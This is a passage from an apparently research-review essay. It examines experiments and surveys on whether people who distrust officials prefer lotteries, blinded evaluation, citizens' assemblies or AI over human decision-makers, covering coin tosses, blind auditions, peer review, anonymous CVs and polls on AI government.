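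Neither experiment measured distrust, but suspicious people had a clear way to act on it. The state lottery was the only procedure the researchers could not influence, and its results were on a public website, so anyone who feared cheating should have voted for it. Most people did not, so they either had no such fear or cared more about playing the game. In *Rituals of Reason*, the published version of the study, Bouacida and Foucart (2025) conclude that people are averse to lotteries, particularly when the alternative resembles a contest of merit. People with a stronger reason for suspicion than a two-dollar bonus might well choose differently.

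### Coin tosses and partial doctors

Football officials replaced the coin toss with penalty kicks as a tiebreaker because of a similar dislike of chance. Italy had reached the final of the 1968 European championship by winning a toss against the Soviet Union. Keren and Teigen (2010) suggest in *Decisions by coin toss* that penalties are also partly a lottery, but that the players' skill conceals the role of chance.

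Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students, to find out when people will accept a coin toss. In the first, a hospital had one intensive care bed for two people injured in a car crash: a 69-year-old woman who had done nothing wrong, and a 32-year-old man who had caused the accident but had longer to live. Of the participants asked to weigh the arguments, 59% thought them equally strong, but only 17% of a separate group, asked what the doctors should do, chose to toss a coin. The rest preferred to choose a patient, even though many of them presumably had no good reason to favor one over the other.

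Coin tosses got slightly more support when people were asked about fairness. In the next experiment, 76% judged the two sides' arguments equally fair, and 36% thought a coin toss was the fairest way to choose. People were much more willing to toss a coin over trivial matters, and 52% would do so to decide between a play and a concert. Support also rose, from 23% to 48%, when Keren and Teigen stressed that the two doctors were deadlocked.

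The wording made even more difference. Only 30% of participants would toss a coin to decide who got the bed, but 67% would use "a random device" and 78% would give both patients an equal chance, although all three amount to the same thing. People who say they support random selection may therefore not have been picturing an actual draw.

In the experiment most relevant to distrustful publics, Keren and Teigen asked 81 people to consider a doctor who had to give a kidney to either John, who was younger, or Robert, whose operation was more likely to succeed. On a scale from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), participants rated choosing John, choosing Robert, and tossing a coin. Some participants also read that one of the patients was a distant relative of the doctor.

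Without the family connection, the coin toss scored 3.7 and the doctor's two possible choices averaged 6.4. With it, the scores were 5.5 and 6.1. Suspicion cut the coin's disadvantage from 2.7 points to 0.6, and the remaining difference was not significant. The result is quite similar to those of the experiments with machines, where a reason to suspect the human also removed most of the objection to the alternative but did not make people prefer it.

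Oddly, the rating for the doctor's decision fell very little, to 6.1, when the kidney went to the doctor's own relative. Participants seem to have become more tolerant of a coin toss without becoming much less tolerant of the doctor. Perhaps a distant relative gave them too little reason for suspicion, or perhaps they thought the medical arguments were good enough whoever benefited. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

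In this story the doctor's choice has a medical reason and the coin toss has none, so the result suggests that people are more willing to give up reasons when they doubt the decision-maker's motives. Distrust would have to work this way to make people more tolerant of unexplained machine decisions. But the result doesn't test whether it does, because a machine-learning model, unlike a coin, can have a hidden bias towards one patient. The case was also too urgent to ask a doctor who knew neither patient, which would have been the obvious remedy.

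### A vaccine lottery in fourteen countries

Many people would probably choose that remedy if they could. In *Lottery or Triage*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Participants read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses. Half read that the clinic drew 500 of the nurses' names from a large container. The other half read that a committee of expert physicians reviewed the nurses' medical histories and picked the 500 who would benefit most. The physicians had no connection with the clinic and did not know any of the nurses.

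Participants rated how appropriate the method was, from 0 to 100. The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61. The committee scored higher in every country, although in India the difference could be due to chance. The table shows seven of the countries.

| Country | Expert committee | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 51 | 21 |
| France | 54 | 22 |
| Spain | 61 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 66 | 34 |
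| United States | 64 | 50 |
| China | 69 | 61 |
| India | 70 | 62 |

Chileans gave both methods the lowest ratings of any country and Indians gave both the highest, so some of the variation may reflect how readily people in each country agree with a statement on a slider. That can't explain all of it, because the lottery's average varied by 41 points between countries and the committee's by only 19. In most countries the most common rating for the lottery was zero. The samples also differ. The researchers recruited Chileans through Facebook advertisements, and their Indian participants lived mainly in cities.

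Both methods were impartial, so impartiality cannot explain the committee's lead of 24 points. Participants evidently wanted the doses to go where they would do the most good. Wanting a decision to be based on reasons is different from wanting to hear those reasons, and the committee in the story never explained its choices to the nurses. A nurse who missed out would have known what the physicians were looking for but not why she had fallen short. Participants still preferred the committee to a draw, which suggests that people can accept an unexplained decision if they trust that competent people made it for a good purpose.

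Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their description made the committee sound better than any real one. Physicians would find it hard to rank 1,000 nurses accurately, and participants who knew this might have rated the committee lower. The researchers also told participants that nobody on the committee had favourites. Judging by the kidney experiment, a committee of the nurses' friends would have had a much smaller lead.

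The study's main comparisons cover country, age, gender, income, education and political ideology, but not trust, so they don't show whether people who distrust doctors or governments rated the lottery higher. People on the political right rated the lottery at 50 and people on the left at 28, but those on the right also liked the committee more, so distrust of experts is not an obvious explanation. Thomas and colleagues also cite a study by Awad and others, which found polarised opinion, with large groups favouring either detailed medical criteria or none at all. Distrust might distinguish the two groups, but that is only a guess.

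Thomas and colleagues report a study by Bruine de Bruin and others of whether people would refuse a vaccine after being passed over for one. The probability of refusal was 22% higher when a lottery had decided who went first than when the method was unspecified. It was higher still when the authorities had given priority to particular groups, such as high-risk people in shared housing. This suggests that giving a reason does not always help, but refusing a vaccine is a poor measure of perceived legitimacy. Someone who learns that high-risk people went first may sensibly conclude that her own risk is low.

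### Draws that the public can check

A lottery is impartial only if nobody rigs it, and people who expect officials to cheat will expect them to rig lotteries too. Many official lotteries do little to reassure them. Bouacida and Foucart note that the school systems in Washington DC, New York and Denver tell parents that an algorithm generates a random number for each child, but parents cannot check how it does so. A suspicious parent has no more reason to trust this than any other computer program.

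The bonus lottery in their own experiment avoided the problem by using numbers that somebody else would draw in public the next day. A town could allocate its pitches for food stalls in the same way. It would number the fifty qualified applicants from 0 to 49, publish the list, and announce that the winners will be those whose numbers end in either of the first two different digits drawn in the next day's state lottery. Each digit matches five applicants, so ten would win and everyone would have a one in five chance. The woman could work out the result from the newspaper. To cheat, the official would have to rig the state lottery or tamper with the list beforehand, for example by disqualifying her. The draw can't prevent an unfair disqualification, so she would still want reasons from whoever decided which applicants qualified.

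Citizens' assemblies are a harder case because the organisers usually want a panel that matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education, but the volunteers don't match it. Drawing names from a hat would often produce an unrepresentative panel. The organisers can instead use software that finds panels meeting all the quotas and chooses one at random, with probabilities that make the volunteers' chances as equal as possible, but observers can't tell whether the software really chose at random.

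In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and colleagues described a way to make the random choice outside the computer. The software first produces a list of, say, 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas. The organisers publish the list, number the panels from 000 to 999, and draw three numbered balls in front of an audience to pick the digits of the winning panel. A volunteer can count how many panels include her. If she is on 80 of them, her chance is 8%, and she can compare it with other people's.

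This makes the lottery slightly less fair. The software might ideally give one panel a probability of 0.1234, but on a list of 1,000 that panel must appear 123 or 124 times. Each rounding error is tiny, but a volunteer may belong to many panels, so the errors in her overall chance could add up. Flanigan and colleagues proved limits on how much fairness the method can lose and found, using data from real assemblies, that it works well in practice.

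The volunteers don't need to understand the software that compiled the list. They can check that every panel meets the quotas, that volunteers have reasonably equal chances of being chosen and that the balls are fair. A mistake or a trick in the software would matter only if it affected the list, where people could look for it. The volunteers would still have to trust the organisers to invite people fairly and set sensible quotas.

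It is uncertain whether distrustful people would accept such a draw more readily. The state lottery in Bouacida and Foucart's experiments was easy to check, yet far more participants chose rock-paper-scissors. Balls in a drum are also the kind of concrete device that Keren and Teigen's participants disliked. But when those participants had to pick among several random methods, they most often chose the coin, which they also considered the fairest. None of these experiments compared a draw that people could check with one they could not, or measured whether the difference matters more to people who distrust officials.

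The same techniques would help less with an inscrutable model. An office could seal a copy of its program before anyone applied and later prove that it had used that copy for everybody. Bouacida and Foucart did something similar with the paintings. Participants could download a locked file of the researcher's choices beforehand, and they got the password the next day. The file proved that he had not changed his answers after seeing their guesses, but it could not show why he liked one painting better than another. That hardly matters for a bonus of $1.60, but an applicant for a permit would want to know whether the program had marked her down for where she came from. A sealed copy would prove only that it had treated everyone from there the same way.

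## Field studies of blind review

A town that wants to stop its permit office from marking people down for where they come from could keep that information from whoever decides. It could still publish its criteria and give every applicant full reasons.

Studies of blinding therefore provide evidence mainly about the appeal of impartiality, and so indirectly about preference for machines, but not about tolerance of unexplained decisions. Most also test only whether blinding changes who gets selected, not whether the people being judged think it fairer, and either effect could occur without the other.

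### Auditions behind a screen

Until the 1970s, the music directors of leading American orchestras largely handpicked their players, and most contenders were male students of a select group of teachers. Orchestras then began to advertise vacancies widely and put ordinary players on audition committees, as Goldin and Rouse (2000) describe in *Orchestrating Impartiality*. Committees could still recognise favourites, so most orchestras also hid candidates behind a screen, "to ensure, or at least give the impression of, impartiality".

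The screen that hides candidates in a blind orchestra audition is usually a heavy cloth or a room divider. Some orchestras also roll out a carpet to muffle footsteps, or ask a woman to take off her shoes so that the committee hears the personnel manager's footsteps instead of hers. Each candidate has a number and plays for five to ten minutes, mostly music that the orchestra announced in advance. Candidates therefore know what the committee will judge, but those who are rejected may never learn why.

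Goldin and Rouse obtained the audition records of eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians. Overall, women did slightly worse relative to men in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse suspected that the screens had attracted weaker female candidates, so they looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table shows how often these musicians went through to the next round or, in the final, won.

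| Round | Women, no screen | Women, screen | Men, no screen | Men, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 19% of 93 | 29% of 112 | 22% of 187 | 20% of 247 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 13% of 15 | 20% of 20 | 0% of 8 | 8% of 12 |
| Semifinal | 57% of 44 | 38% of 65 | 30% of 44 | 37% of 68 |
| Final | 9% of 23 | 24% of 17 | 13% of 15 | 0% of 12 |

Newspapers and lecturers have often repeated the study's conclusion that a screen makes a woman 50% more likely to get through certain preliminary rounds and several times more likely to win a final. The first figure matches the top row, where 29% is about one and a half times 19%. The second is based on very few cases, since women won four of 17 finals with a screen and two of 23 without.

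Goldin and Rouse also adjusted for the year, the instrument and other factors. They then estimated that the screen improved women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points (standard error 7) in preliminaries without a semifinal and by 33 points (standard error 18) in finals, but reduced them by 24 points (standard error 13) in semifinals. All three estimates are imprecise. The estimated effect on being hired was about 1 point, and a separate analysis of 1,128 new players at 11 orchestras gave a larger effect of 7.5 points, but neither was significant. Goldin and Rouse acknowledge these problems and rely on the weight of the evidence as a whole.

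Critics give the blind-audition study much less weight. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* notes that the lowest p-value in the main analysis is 0.042, which rises to about 0.33 after a correction for running eight tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in Reason's *Junk science*, objects to making so much of estimates with such large standard errors. These objections are sound, and the study doesn't establish that screens helped women get jobs. In the study's defence, The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) points out that it doesn't show screens made no difference either.

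Screens also leave the music director considerable power. Only 17% of the final rounds in the records were blind, and the director almost always took part in the final and could ignore the committee's advice. A distrustful musician might reasonably suspect that the blind first round is there to make the final look fairer.

### Reviewers who can't see the author

Academic conferences allow a better test because several reviewers judge the same paper. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment on 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Each paper normally had two reviewers who knew who wrote it (single-blind) and two who didn't (double-blind).

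Reviewers who saw authors' names favoured well-known authors and institutions. Their odds of giving a favourable review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. At the first of these ratios, a reviewer who would accept 25% of papers by unknown authors would accept 35% of equally good papers by famous ones. Papers with a female author did somewhat worse when reviewers saw the names, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

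The conference switched to double-blind review the following year. But *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that, under plausible conditions, the statistical test can report a bias that doesn't exist with a probability of 0.5 or higher. One reason is that Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the blind reviewers' scores, which are a rough guide, since the correlation between two blind reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, a rough measure misses some of the difference, and the missed part can show up in the test as favouritism. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and half of them could see the authors' names when bidding.

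Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided the bidding problem at a neuroscience conference by assigning papers at random. Two blind and two non-blind reviewers, from a pool of 245, scored each of the 657 submissions. Non-blind reviewers scored students' papers nearly 0.25 standard deviations below other people's, and blinding cut this gap by more than 60%. Blinding also cut the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by around 30%, but had no significant effect on the gap between men and women.

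Blinding didn't make the reviewers worse at spotting good work. Uchida found that, five years later, the papers blind reviewers would have accepted had been cited about as often as those non-blind reviewers would have accepted. This is the best evidence that blinding can improve normative legitimacy, because it reduced the influence of status without visibly reducing the quality of the papers chosen. However, the reviewers saw only a two-page summary of each paper, and might have relied less on names if they had read the full papers.

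In a second large trial, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) had 530 conference submissions reviewed both single-blind and double-blind. The results were less clear-cut. Single-blind reviewers favoured senior co-authors and rated Asian first authors lower than White ones, but male first authors had a slight advantage under both systems, and a larger one under double-blind review. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under the two systems, partly because reviewers' scores are so noisy. An author rejected under double-blind review can be fairly sure that her name didn't count against her, but different reviewers might have accepted her paper.

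*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) finds that language models can narrow down who probably wrote an anonymous paper, and concludes that blinding reduces the risk of recognition but doesn't eliminate it. Many authors also post their papers online before review begins, which can reveal their names to reviewers. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared papers that were already public with those that weren't, among over 18,000 submissions to a large AI conference. Ratings rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions in both groups, but slightly more steeply for papers that were already public. The difference was at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and authors who post early may differ in other ways.

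The same researchers then had AI models review 600 of the papers, changing only the description of the author. Four of the five models gave higher ratings, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, when the author was a famous senior researcher rather than a little-known one. People who choose a program to escape favouritism assume that it has no favourites, but these results suggest that it may need blinding as much as an official does.

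### Anonymous job applications in France

Employers seldom use blinding in hiring. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, cite their survey of more than 800 human resources professionals, 81% of whom had never worked anywhere that used it. Governments have shown more interest, and the French public employment service tested blinding in a randomised trial.

In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated a trial of anonymous CVs. The researchers randomly assigned volunteer firms to receive CVs with or without names. Firms that received anonymous CVs became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, the government then abandoned a plan to make anonymous CVs compulsory.

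Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. Firms that volunteer for such a programme may already treat minority candidates well, so that hiding names removes an advantage instead of a handicap. Recruiters may also make allowances for minority candidates. For example, a recruiter might attribute a two-year gap in a CV to discrimination, but she is less able to do so when the name is hidden.

Blinding has had similar effects on women. In an Australian trial with more than 2,000 public service managers, hiding applicants' sex made women less likely to reach the shortlist. *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), an article from the advocacy group Independent Women, attributes this to senior managers who already slightly favoured women. *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* reports an experiment in which women set themselves lower performance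 targets than equally able men. Women were more likely to be hired when employers knew candidates' sex, apparently because employers allowed for these lower targets.

Blinding therefore helps people the judge would have treated unfairly, but it can hurt those the judge would have treated generously. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, which reviews trials in Europe, Canada and Australia, concludes that anonymity can reduce some barriers but should be used with caution. The woman with the food stall believes that her official takes bribes, so she has good reason to want him blinded. She might do better under her own name if the official were sympathetic and knew how hard it was for newcomers to find a site.

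### What the people being judged make of it

Some people have demanded blind review. Goldin and Rouse mention Earl Madison, an African-American cellist who sued the New York Philharmonic in 1968, arguing that its auditions were discriminatory because it didn't use a screen. The orchestra lost on its hiring of substitutes but won on its hiring of permanent players. Madison distrusted the orchestra, but the remedy he wanted was a screen between him and its human judges.

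*Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) describes a French online service that let job-seekers choose whether employers saw their names at first contact. Across roughly 1.3 million applications in 2014 and 2015, only about 20% of candidates released their names. Candidates hid their names more often as they made more applications, perhaps because rejection had made them suspicious. But women were about 2 percentage points more likely than men to reveal their names, so fear of sexism probably wasn't the main motive. Many candidates may also have stuck with whatever the form suggested. In an experiment by Fath and colleagues, people with hiring experience chose to see potentially biasing details 22% of the time if they had to ask for them and 32% of the time if they had to decline them.

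Boring and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 2,488 candidates in the final sample. Candidates took a short test of coding skills and chose between a sure payment and applying to a recruiter, which would earn them a dollar if the recruiter hired them. Every CV listed the candidate's education, favourite subject and some of their test results, and the non-blind version added their age and gender. Women were less willing to apply than men, but the gap was about a quarter smaller with blind CVs. Women's caution was justified, because recruiters who saw candidates' gender were less likely to hire women than men with the same CV.

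The researchers then told every candidate, truthfully, that one recruiter had turned them down. Among women and people aged 45 or over, a blind rejection reduced willingness to apply again more than a non-blind one did. They could blame prejudice for a non-blind rejection, but a blind one seemed to reflect their ability. This suggests that people believe a blind decision even when it goes against them. Such belief is only part of perceived legitimacy, since someone can give up applying and still resent the process. Nobody received reasons for either kind of rejection, so the experiment doesn't test tolerance of opacity or any benefit from it.

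Self-interest also affected what candidates wanted. After being rejected in a blind review, men came to prefer applications that showed their age and gender, presumably because they expected the stereotype of a coder to help them. Candidates who were rejected when their real characteristics were shown wanted more blinding, whatever their age or gender. Similarly, Claudy and colleagues found that most people were happy to accept a biased manager if the bias was in their favour.

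### Telling applicants that an algorithm is blind

Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair* reports an experiment by Yakov Bart, Lily Morse and Mike Teodorescu on applicants' views of fairness. They gave participants different descriptions of a hiring algorithm. In one version, it ignored race, gender, age and other legally protected characteristics. In another, it monitored its results to make sure that, for example, men and women got interviews at similar rates. In a third, it gave equally qualified applicants the same chance of an interview regardless of those characteristics.

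Participants rated the blind algorithm the fairest, thought better of a company that used one, and were more willing to apply there. The other descriptions either made no difference compared with a control group or were unpopular. Women and non-binary people accounted for most of the effect, which was insignificant among men. This fits Pethig and Kroenung's finding that women are more likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is a man, and suggests that blinding appeals most to people who expect bias. But gender is only a rough proxy for distrust. The experiment also can't show whether participants would have preferred an algorithm to a person, because they all judged algorithms.

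The result is mild evidence against a benefit from opacity. People liked the algorithm more once they learned something about how it worked, but they should have liked it less if mystery were part of its appeal. However, they learned only a general rule, not why the algorithm had rejected anyone. A rejected applicant who knows that the algorithm ignored her age still doesn't know whether her degree or her work experience led to her rejection.

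The unpopular descriptions show that openness can also lower ratings. A company whose algorithm aims for equal interview rates might get better ratings by not disclosing that aim. That would mean only that people object to this particular rule.

The blind algorithm may not be the fairest either. Fath and colleagues point out that a program that rejects everyone with a gap in employment will reject more women than men, even if it never learns anyone's sex, because women more often have such gaps. An algorithm that monitors its results for sex differences might catch the problem, but participants didn't reward such algorithms. A company that only wanted to seem legitimate would therefore choose blindness and stop looking for indirect discrimination.

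People who apply for jobs online must also take the company's word for what its software looks at, whereas a violinist can see the screen in front of her. The woman with the food stall couldn't be sure that a blinded clerk didn't know which site plan was hers, because a corrupt official could tell him. A town could reduce this risk by having another authority remove the names and hold them until the clerk decides.

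The experiments that offered people a biased human or a program did not include an official who never learns who the applicants are and gives reasons for each decision. Researchers could add that option. If distrustful people liked this official as much as the program, their preference for machines would mostly be a preference for impartiality, which they could have without giving up the explanation.

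## Surveys on replacing politicians with random citizens or AI

Pollsters have asked people about replacing officials or politicians with randomly chosen citizens or with AI, and Albania has already appointed an AI minister. If distrustful people mainly want someone impartial, they should support both replacements more than trusting people do. They do support random citizens more, but the evidence on AI is weaker, and some of it suggests that they support AI less.

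The polls on AI provide evidence about whether people prefer machines to politicians, but little about how they view unexplained decisions, because respondents generally weren't told whether the AI would give reasons.

### Letting random citizens decide

*Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) analyses the answers of 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries to the largest survey on sortition, conducted in March and early April 2020. Respondents were asked how good an idea it would be to let a group of citizens, selected by lot, deliberate for several days and then make policy decisions instead of politicians. They answered on a scale from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good).

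The average answer was 4.3. About 18% of respondents chose 0, the strongest opposition, and 6% chose 10, the strongest support.

Support for sortition was much higher among people with a low opinion of those in power. The researchers measured this attitude, which is close to institutional distrust, by asking whether "the government is run by a few big interests looking out for themselves" and whether officials use their power to improve people's lives. The published regression coefficient (0.66 for each of three steps) implies that people with the worst opinion of elites rated sortition about 2 points higher than people with the best opinion, although the paper's text puts the difference at 2.7. The pattern held in nearly all the countries.

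Dissatisfaction with how democracy works did not have the same effect. If anything, satisfied people were very slightly keener on sortition. People seem to turn to random citizens because they think badly of those in charge, not because they are unhappy with the system as a whole. This fits Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's idea of stealth democracy, in which people mainly object to self-serving decision-makers.

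The sample matched each country's population in age, gender, education and region, but it came from an online panel, whose members may differ from the rest of the population in other ways. Europe was also entering its first COVID-19 lockdowns at the time, so opinions of governments may have been unusual.

Bedock and Pilet (2020), in *Enraged, Engaged, or Both?*, found an even stronger link with distrust in Belgium. They surveyed 3,142 voters online shortly after the local elections of October 2018. Just under half favoured having the local council consult a body of citizens selected by lot, and 31% favoured replacing the council with such a body.

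The researchers estimated that the probability of wanting to replace the council rose from 5% among the most trusting people to 50% among the most distrustful. The probability of wanting only the advisory body stayed between 16% and 24% at all levels of trust. Distrust therefore seems to increase support for replacing politicians more than support for advising them.

Bedock and Pilet measured distrust by asking people whether they agreed with statements, for example that parties make promises they can't keep and that most politicians are out of touch. Someone can agree with all of these statements without thinking that politicians are corrupt, so the scale matches institutional distrust less closely than the one in the 15-country survey.

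The two studies have conflicting findings on political confidence. In the 15 countries, people who found politics too complicated were more supportive of sortition, but Belgians who felt politically capable were more likely to want to replace the council. The difference may come from the questions, since one of the Belgian statements was "I think I would do an equally good job compared to most elected politicians", and anyone who agrees with that nearly agrees that a random citizen could replace a councillor.

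### Supporting an assembly that will agree with you

People may also like sortition because they expect it to give them the policies they want. Pilet and colleagues tested this by telling half of their respondents the true share of their compatriots who agreed with them on European integration, social benefits and immigration. A random assembly should roughly mirror the population, so people who learn that they are in the majority can expect to get their way.

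People who saw these figures were more supportive of letting an assembly decide an issue when a larger share of their compatriots agreed with them. Support was unrelated to that share among people who didn't see the figures, presumably because they didn't know it. The effect was statistically significant in most versions of the analysis, though in some only at the 10% level.

This weakens the case that sortition would have perceived legitimacy, which requires people to accept decisions that go against them. Someone who supports an assembly because they expect it to cut immigration may well denounce it if it doesn't. Likewise, the woman with the food stall might think less of an impartial program if she learned that it turned down nine stalls out of ten.

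However, self-interest doesn't fully explain the link between support for sortition and a low opinion of elites. The link was much the same among respondents who hadn't seen the figures and had little idea whether an assembly would agree with them.

### Adding citizens without removing politicians

Most people don't want random citizens to take over from politicians. Talukder and Pilet, in *Citizens' support for citizens' assemblies*, broke down the same 15-country data and found average support above the midpoint of 5 only in France and French-speaking Belgium. They conclude that assemblies may be widely popular as an addition to elected bodies but not as a substitute. But in an American experiment they cite, support for assemblies with binding powers was only slightly lower than for advisory ones.

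Studies in France and Belgium found that trust in fellow citizens is one of the best predictors of support for citizens' assemblies. This makes sense because very few people ever serve on one, so everyone else has to leave the decision to strangers. The typical supporter apparently distrusts politicians but thinks well of ordinary people. Someone who wants AI to replace politicians would have to trust whoever builds and runs the AI, and that trust is much less common.

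Citizens' assemblies use a lottery only to choose their members, who then discuss the issue and could explain their decision. A lottery that awards pitches directly involves no discussion or explanation. These surveys are therefore evidence that distrustful people want different decision-makers, but almost no evidence of whether they would accept an unexplained decision.

### What Europeans think of algorithms in government

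Many respondents to the question about random citizens also answered questions about algorithms. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) combines the European survey from spring 2020 with a Canadian one from 2019, for a total of 16,911 respondents in 16 countries. The samples again came from online panels with quotas.

Respondents read that a government might use an algorithm instead of a human to choose whose taxes to audit, which small businesses get loans or who gets priority in a hospital waiting room. They then judged whether each of eight reasons for using algorithms and AI was acceptable. The most popular reason was reducing fraud against the government, which 64% accepted, while only 47% accepted making decisions faster. Overall, 55.6% accepted at least five of the eight reasons, including 19% who accepted all of them. Another 19% accepted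 none.

In a 2019 European survey that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people chose between two statements about being judged by algorithms or humans. Only 16% chose the statement that they preferred algorithms because algorithms are more objective and treat everyone the same. 64% chose the statement that algorithms might be objective, but that they felt uneasy about them and preferred humans. This is fairly strong evidence against a general preference for machines, since most people chose humans even though both statements granted that algorithms may be objective.

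In another 2019 survey, by IE University in Spain, about a quarter of respondents in seven European countries would let an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country", a share between the figures above. Someone could agree because they despise politicians, admire technology, or imagine a clever adviser to the prime minister. All of these surveys predate ChatGPT, so many respondents had probably never knowingly used anything like the systems that governments can now buy.

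People with anti-elite attitudes accepted about as many reasons for algorithmic government as everyone else did, but fewer of the three reasons concerned with fairness. One of those three was to make sure that officials' biases don't influence decisions. If distrustful people prefer machines because machines are impartial, that reason should have especially appealed to them.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest that populists may care less about whether the government is fair, particularly towards minorities. That is possible, but distrust of the government is a simpler explanation. The survey asked about reasons for governments to use algorithms, and people who think selfish interests run the government have little reason to believe its promise to remove bias. They may also suspect that it would build its own biases into the software. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and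 it didn't examine trust in government, which Sidhu and colleagues mention as a factor that might matter.

The comparison with sortition is informative because it comes largely from the same European survey. People with a low opinion of elites were much keener than others on replacing politicians with random citizens, but no keener on algorithms. However, the algorithms would replace human decision-makers rather than politicians, leaving the government in charge. Distrustful people might have answered differently if the algorithms hadn't belonged to the government.

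### The Russians who would replace officials with AI

A Russian poll from May 2026 seems to show that the public wants machines because it distrusts officials. The recruitment site SuperJob found that 55% of economically active Russians supported replacing state officials with AI algorithms and 45% opposed it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Most Russians Want AI to Replace Corrupt Government Officials, Poll Finds*, which relays a report in The Moscow Times.

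Supporters said that algorithms are unbiased, don't get tired and can't be corrupted. Herman Gref, the head of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, has similarly said that programs "do not understand where and why to take a bribe".

The 55% figure needs some caution. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, gives neither the exact question nor the sample size. Lenta.ru's *Переживающих из-за развития ИИ россиян стало больше* (2026) reports that another SuperJob poll, in June, sampled 3,000 adults in 534 towns and villages. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2 points. But a recruitment site may reach an unusual set of people, and a large sample doesn't correct for that.

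The two answers also add up to 100%, so the results include no one without an opinion. In the June poll, on whether people fear the development of AI, 38% found it hard to say. If the same share had been undecided about AI officials, and the rest had split in the same proportions, support would have been 0.62 × 55% ≈ 34%, close to the 31% of Belgians who would replace their council with random citizens.

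In Russia, support was higher among men (61%, against 49% of women), people over 45 (63%) and people earning more than 150,000 rubles a month (68%). These supporters resemble the Europeans who accept algorithmic government and are quite unlike the supporters of sortition. The published results don't compare Russians who distrust officials with those who trust them.

| | Random citizens instead of politicians (Pilet and colleagues) | Algorithms in government (Sidhu and colleagues) | AI instead of officials (UNITED24 Media) |
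|---|---|---|---|
| Age of keener people | Younger | Older | Older |
| Income of keener people | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Education of keener people | Lower | Higher | – |
| People with a low opinion of elites | Much keener | No keener overall, and less keen on fairness reasons | – |

AI appeals more to people who are doing well. They may be more optimistic about technology or, in Russia, may deal with officials more often because they run businesses. If distrust were the main reason for wanting to replace politicians, one would expect the same sort of person to favor both random citizens and AI.

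Russian opponents of the idea asked who would be responsible when the AI failed: "Who to jail for fatal mistakes?" A distrustful person could easily share this concern. A corrupt official can at least go to prison, and someone who thinks the state avoids blame whenever it can may expect it to use an AI as an excuse.

It is also unclear who the Russian respondents imagined would be in control. Natalya Komarova, a former regional governor, once proposed replacing every official except the president with neural networks. People who like that idea don't necessarily distrust the state, since they may trust the president and think that lower officials are failing him. A similar share of respondents, 54%, supported partly replacing members of parliament with AI that would analyse voters' requests, a much more modest job than governing.

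Americans seem less hopeful about such a change. In Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags*, 42% of US adults said replacing federal employees with AI would make public services worse, and 34% said it would make the government less responsive. Verasight asked what people expected rather than what they wanted, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Russian ones.

### Less democratic countries accept AI more

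Russia may be part of a wider pattern. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared average attitudes to AI in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 democracy index. The attitudes came from an online survey of 48,340 adults in late 2024 and early 2025. People in less democratic countries accepted AI more, trusted it more and considered it more trustworthy.

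Much of this reflects other differences between the countries. Each extra point on the democracy score was associated with 0.133 points less acceptance of AI in a simple comparison, but only 0.046 points less after adjustment for age, education, income, knowledge of AI and similar factors. The link between democracy and trust in AI was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. These adjustments are also rather uncertain because they use up to 11 predictors for only 47 countries.

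The pattern does not show that people who distrust their government prefer machines, because differences between countries can be the reverse of differences between people within them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people in a less democratic country distrust officials, and that 60% of the distrustful and 80% of the trusting accept AI. Average acceptance is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66%. Suppose also that in a more democratic country only 30% distrust officials, and that 30% of the distrustful and 50% of the trusting accept AI. Average acceptance there is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50 = 44%. Acceptance is higher in the country with more distrust, even though distrustful people in both countries accept AI less than trusting people do.

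People in less democratic countries may not trust their governments less. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which those in "flawed" democracies reported more trust in government and a more positive attitude to AI than those in full democracies. If this pattern holds more widely, it may be because trust in the state carries over to technology.

Censorship could produce the same result. Where the state promotes AI and controls the press, people hear less about AI's failures and may hesitate to criticise it to a pollster. The results were similar without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so the most extreme cases don't account for the whole pattern. But many of the remaining countries also restrict the press to some degree.

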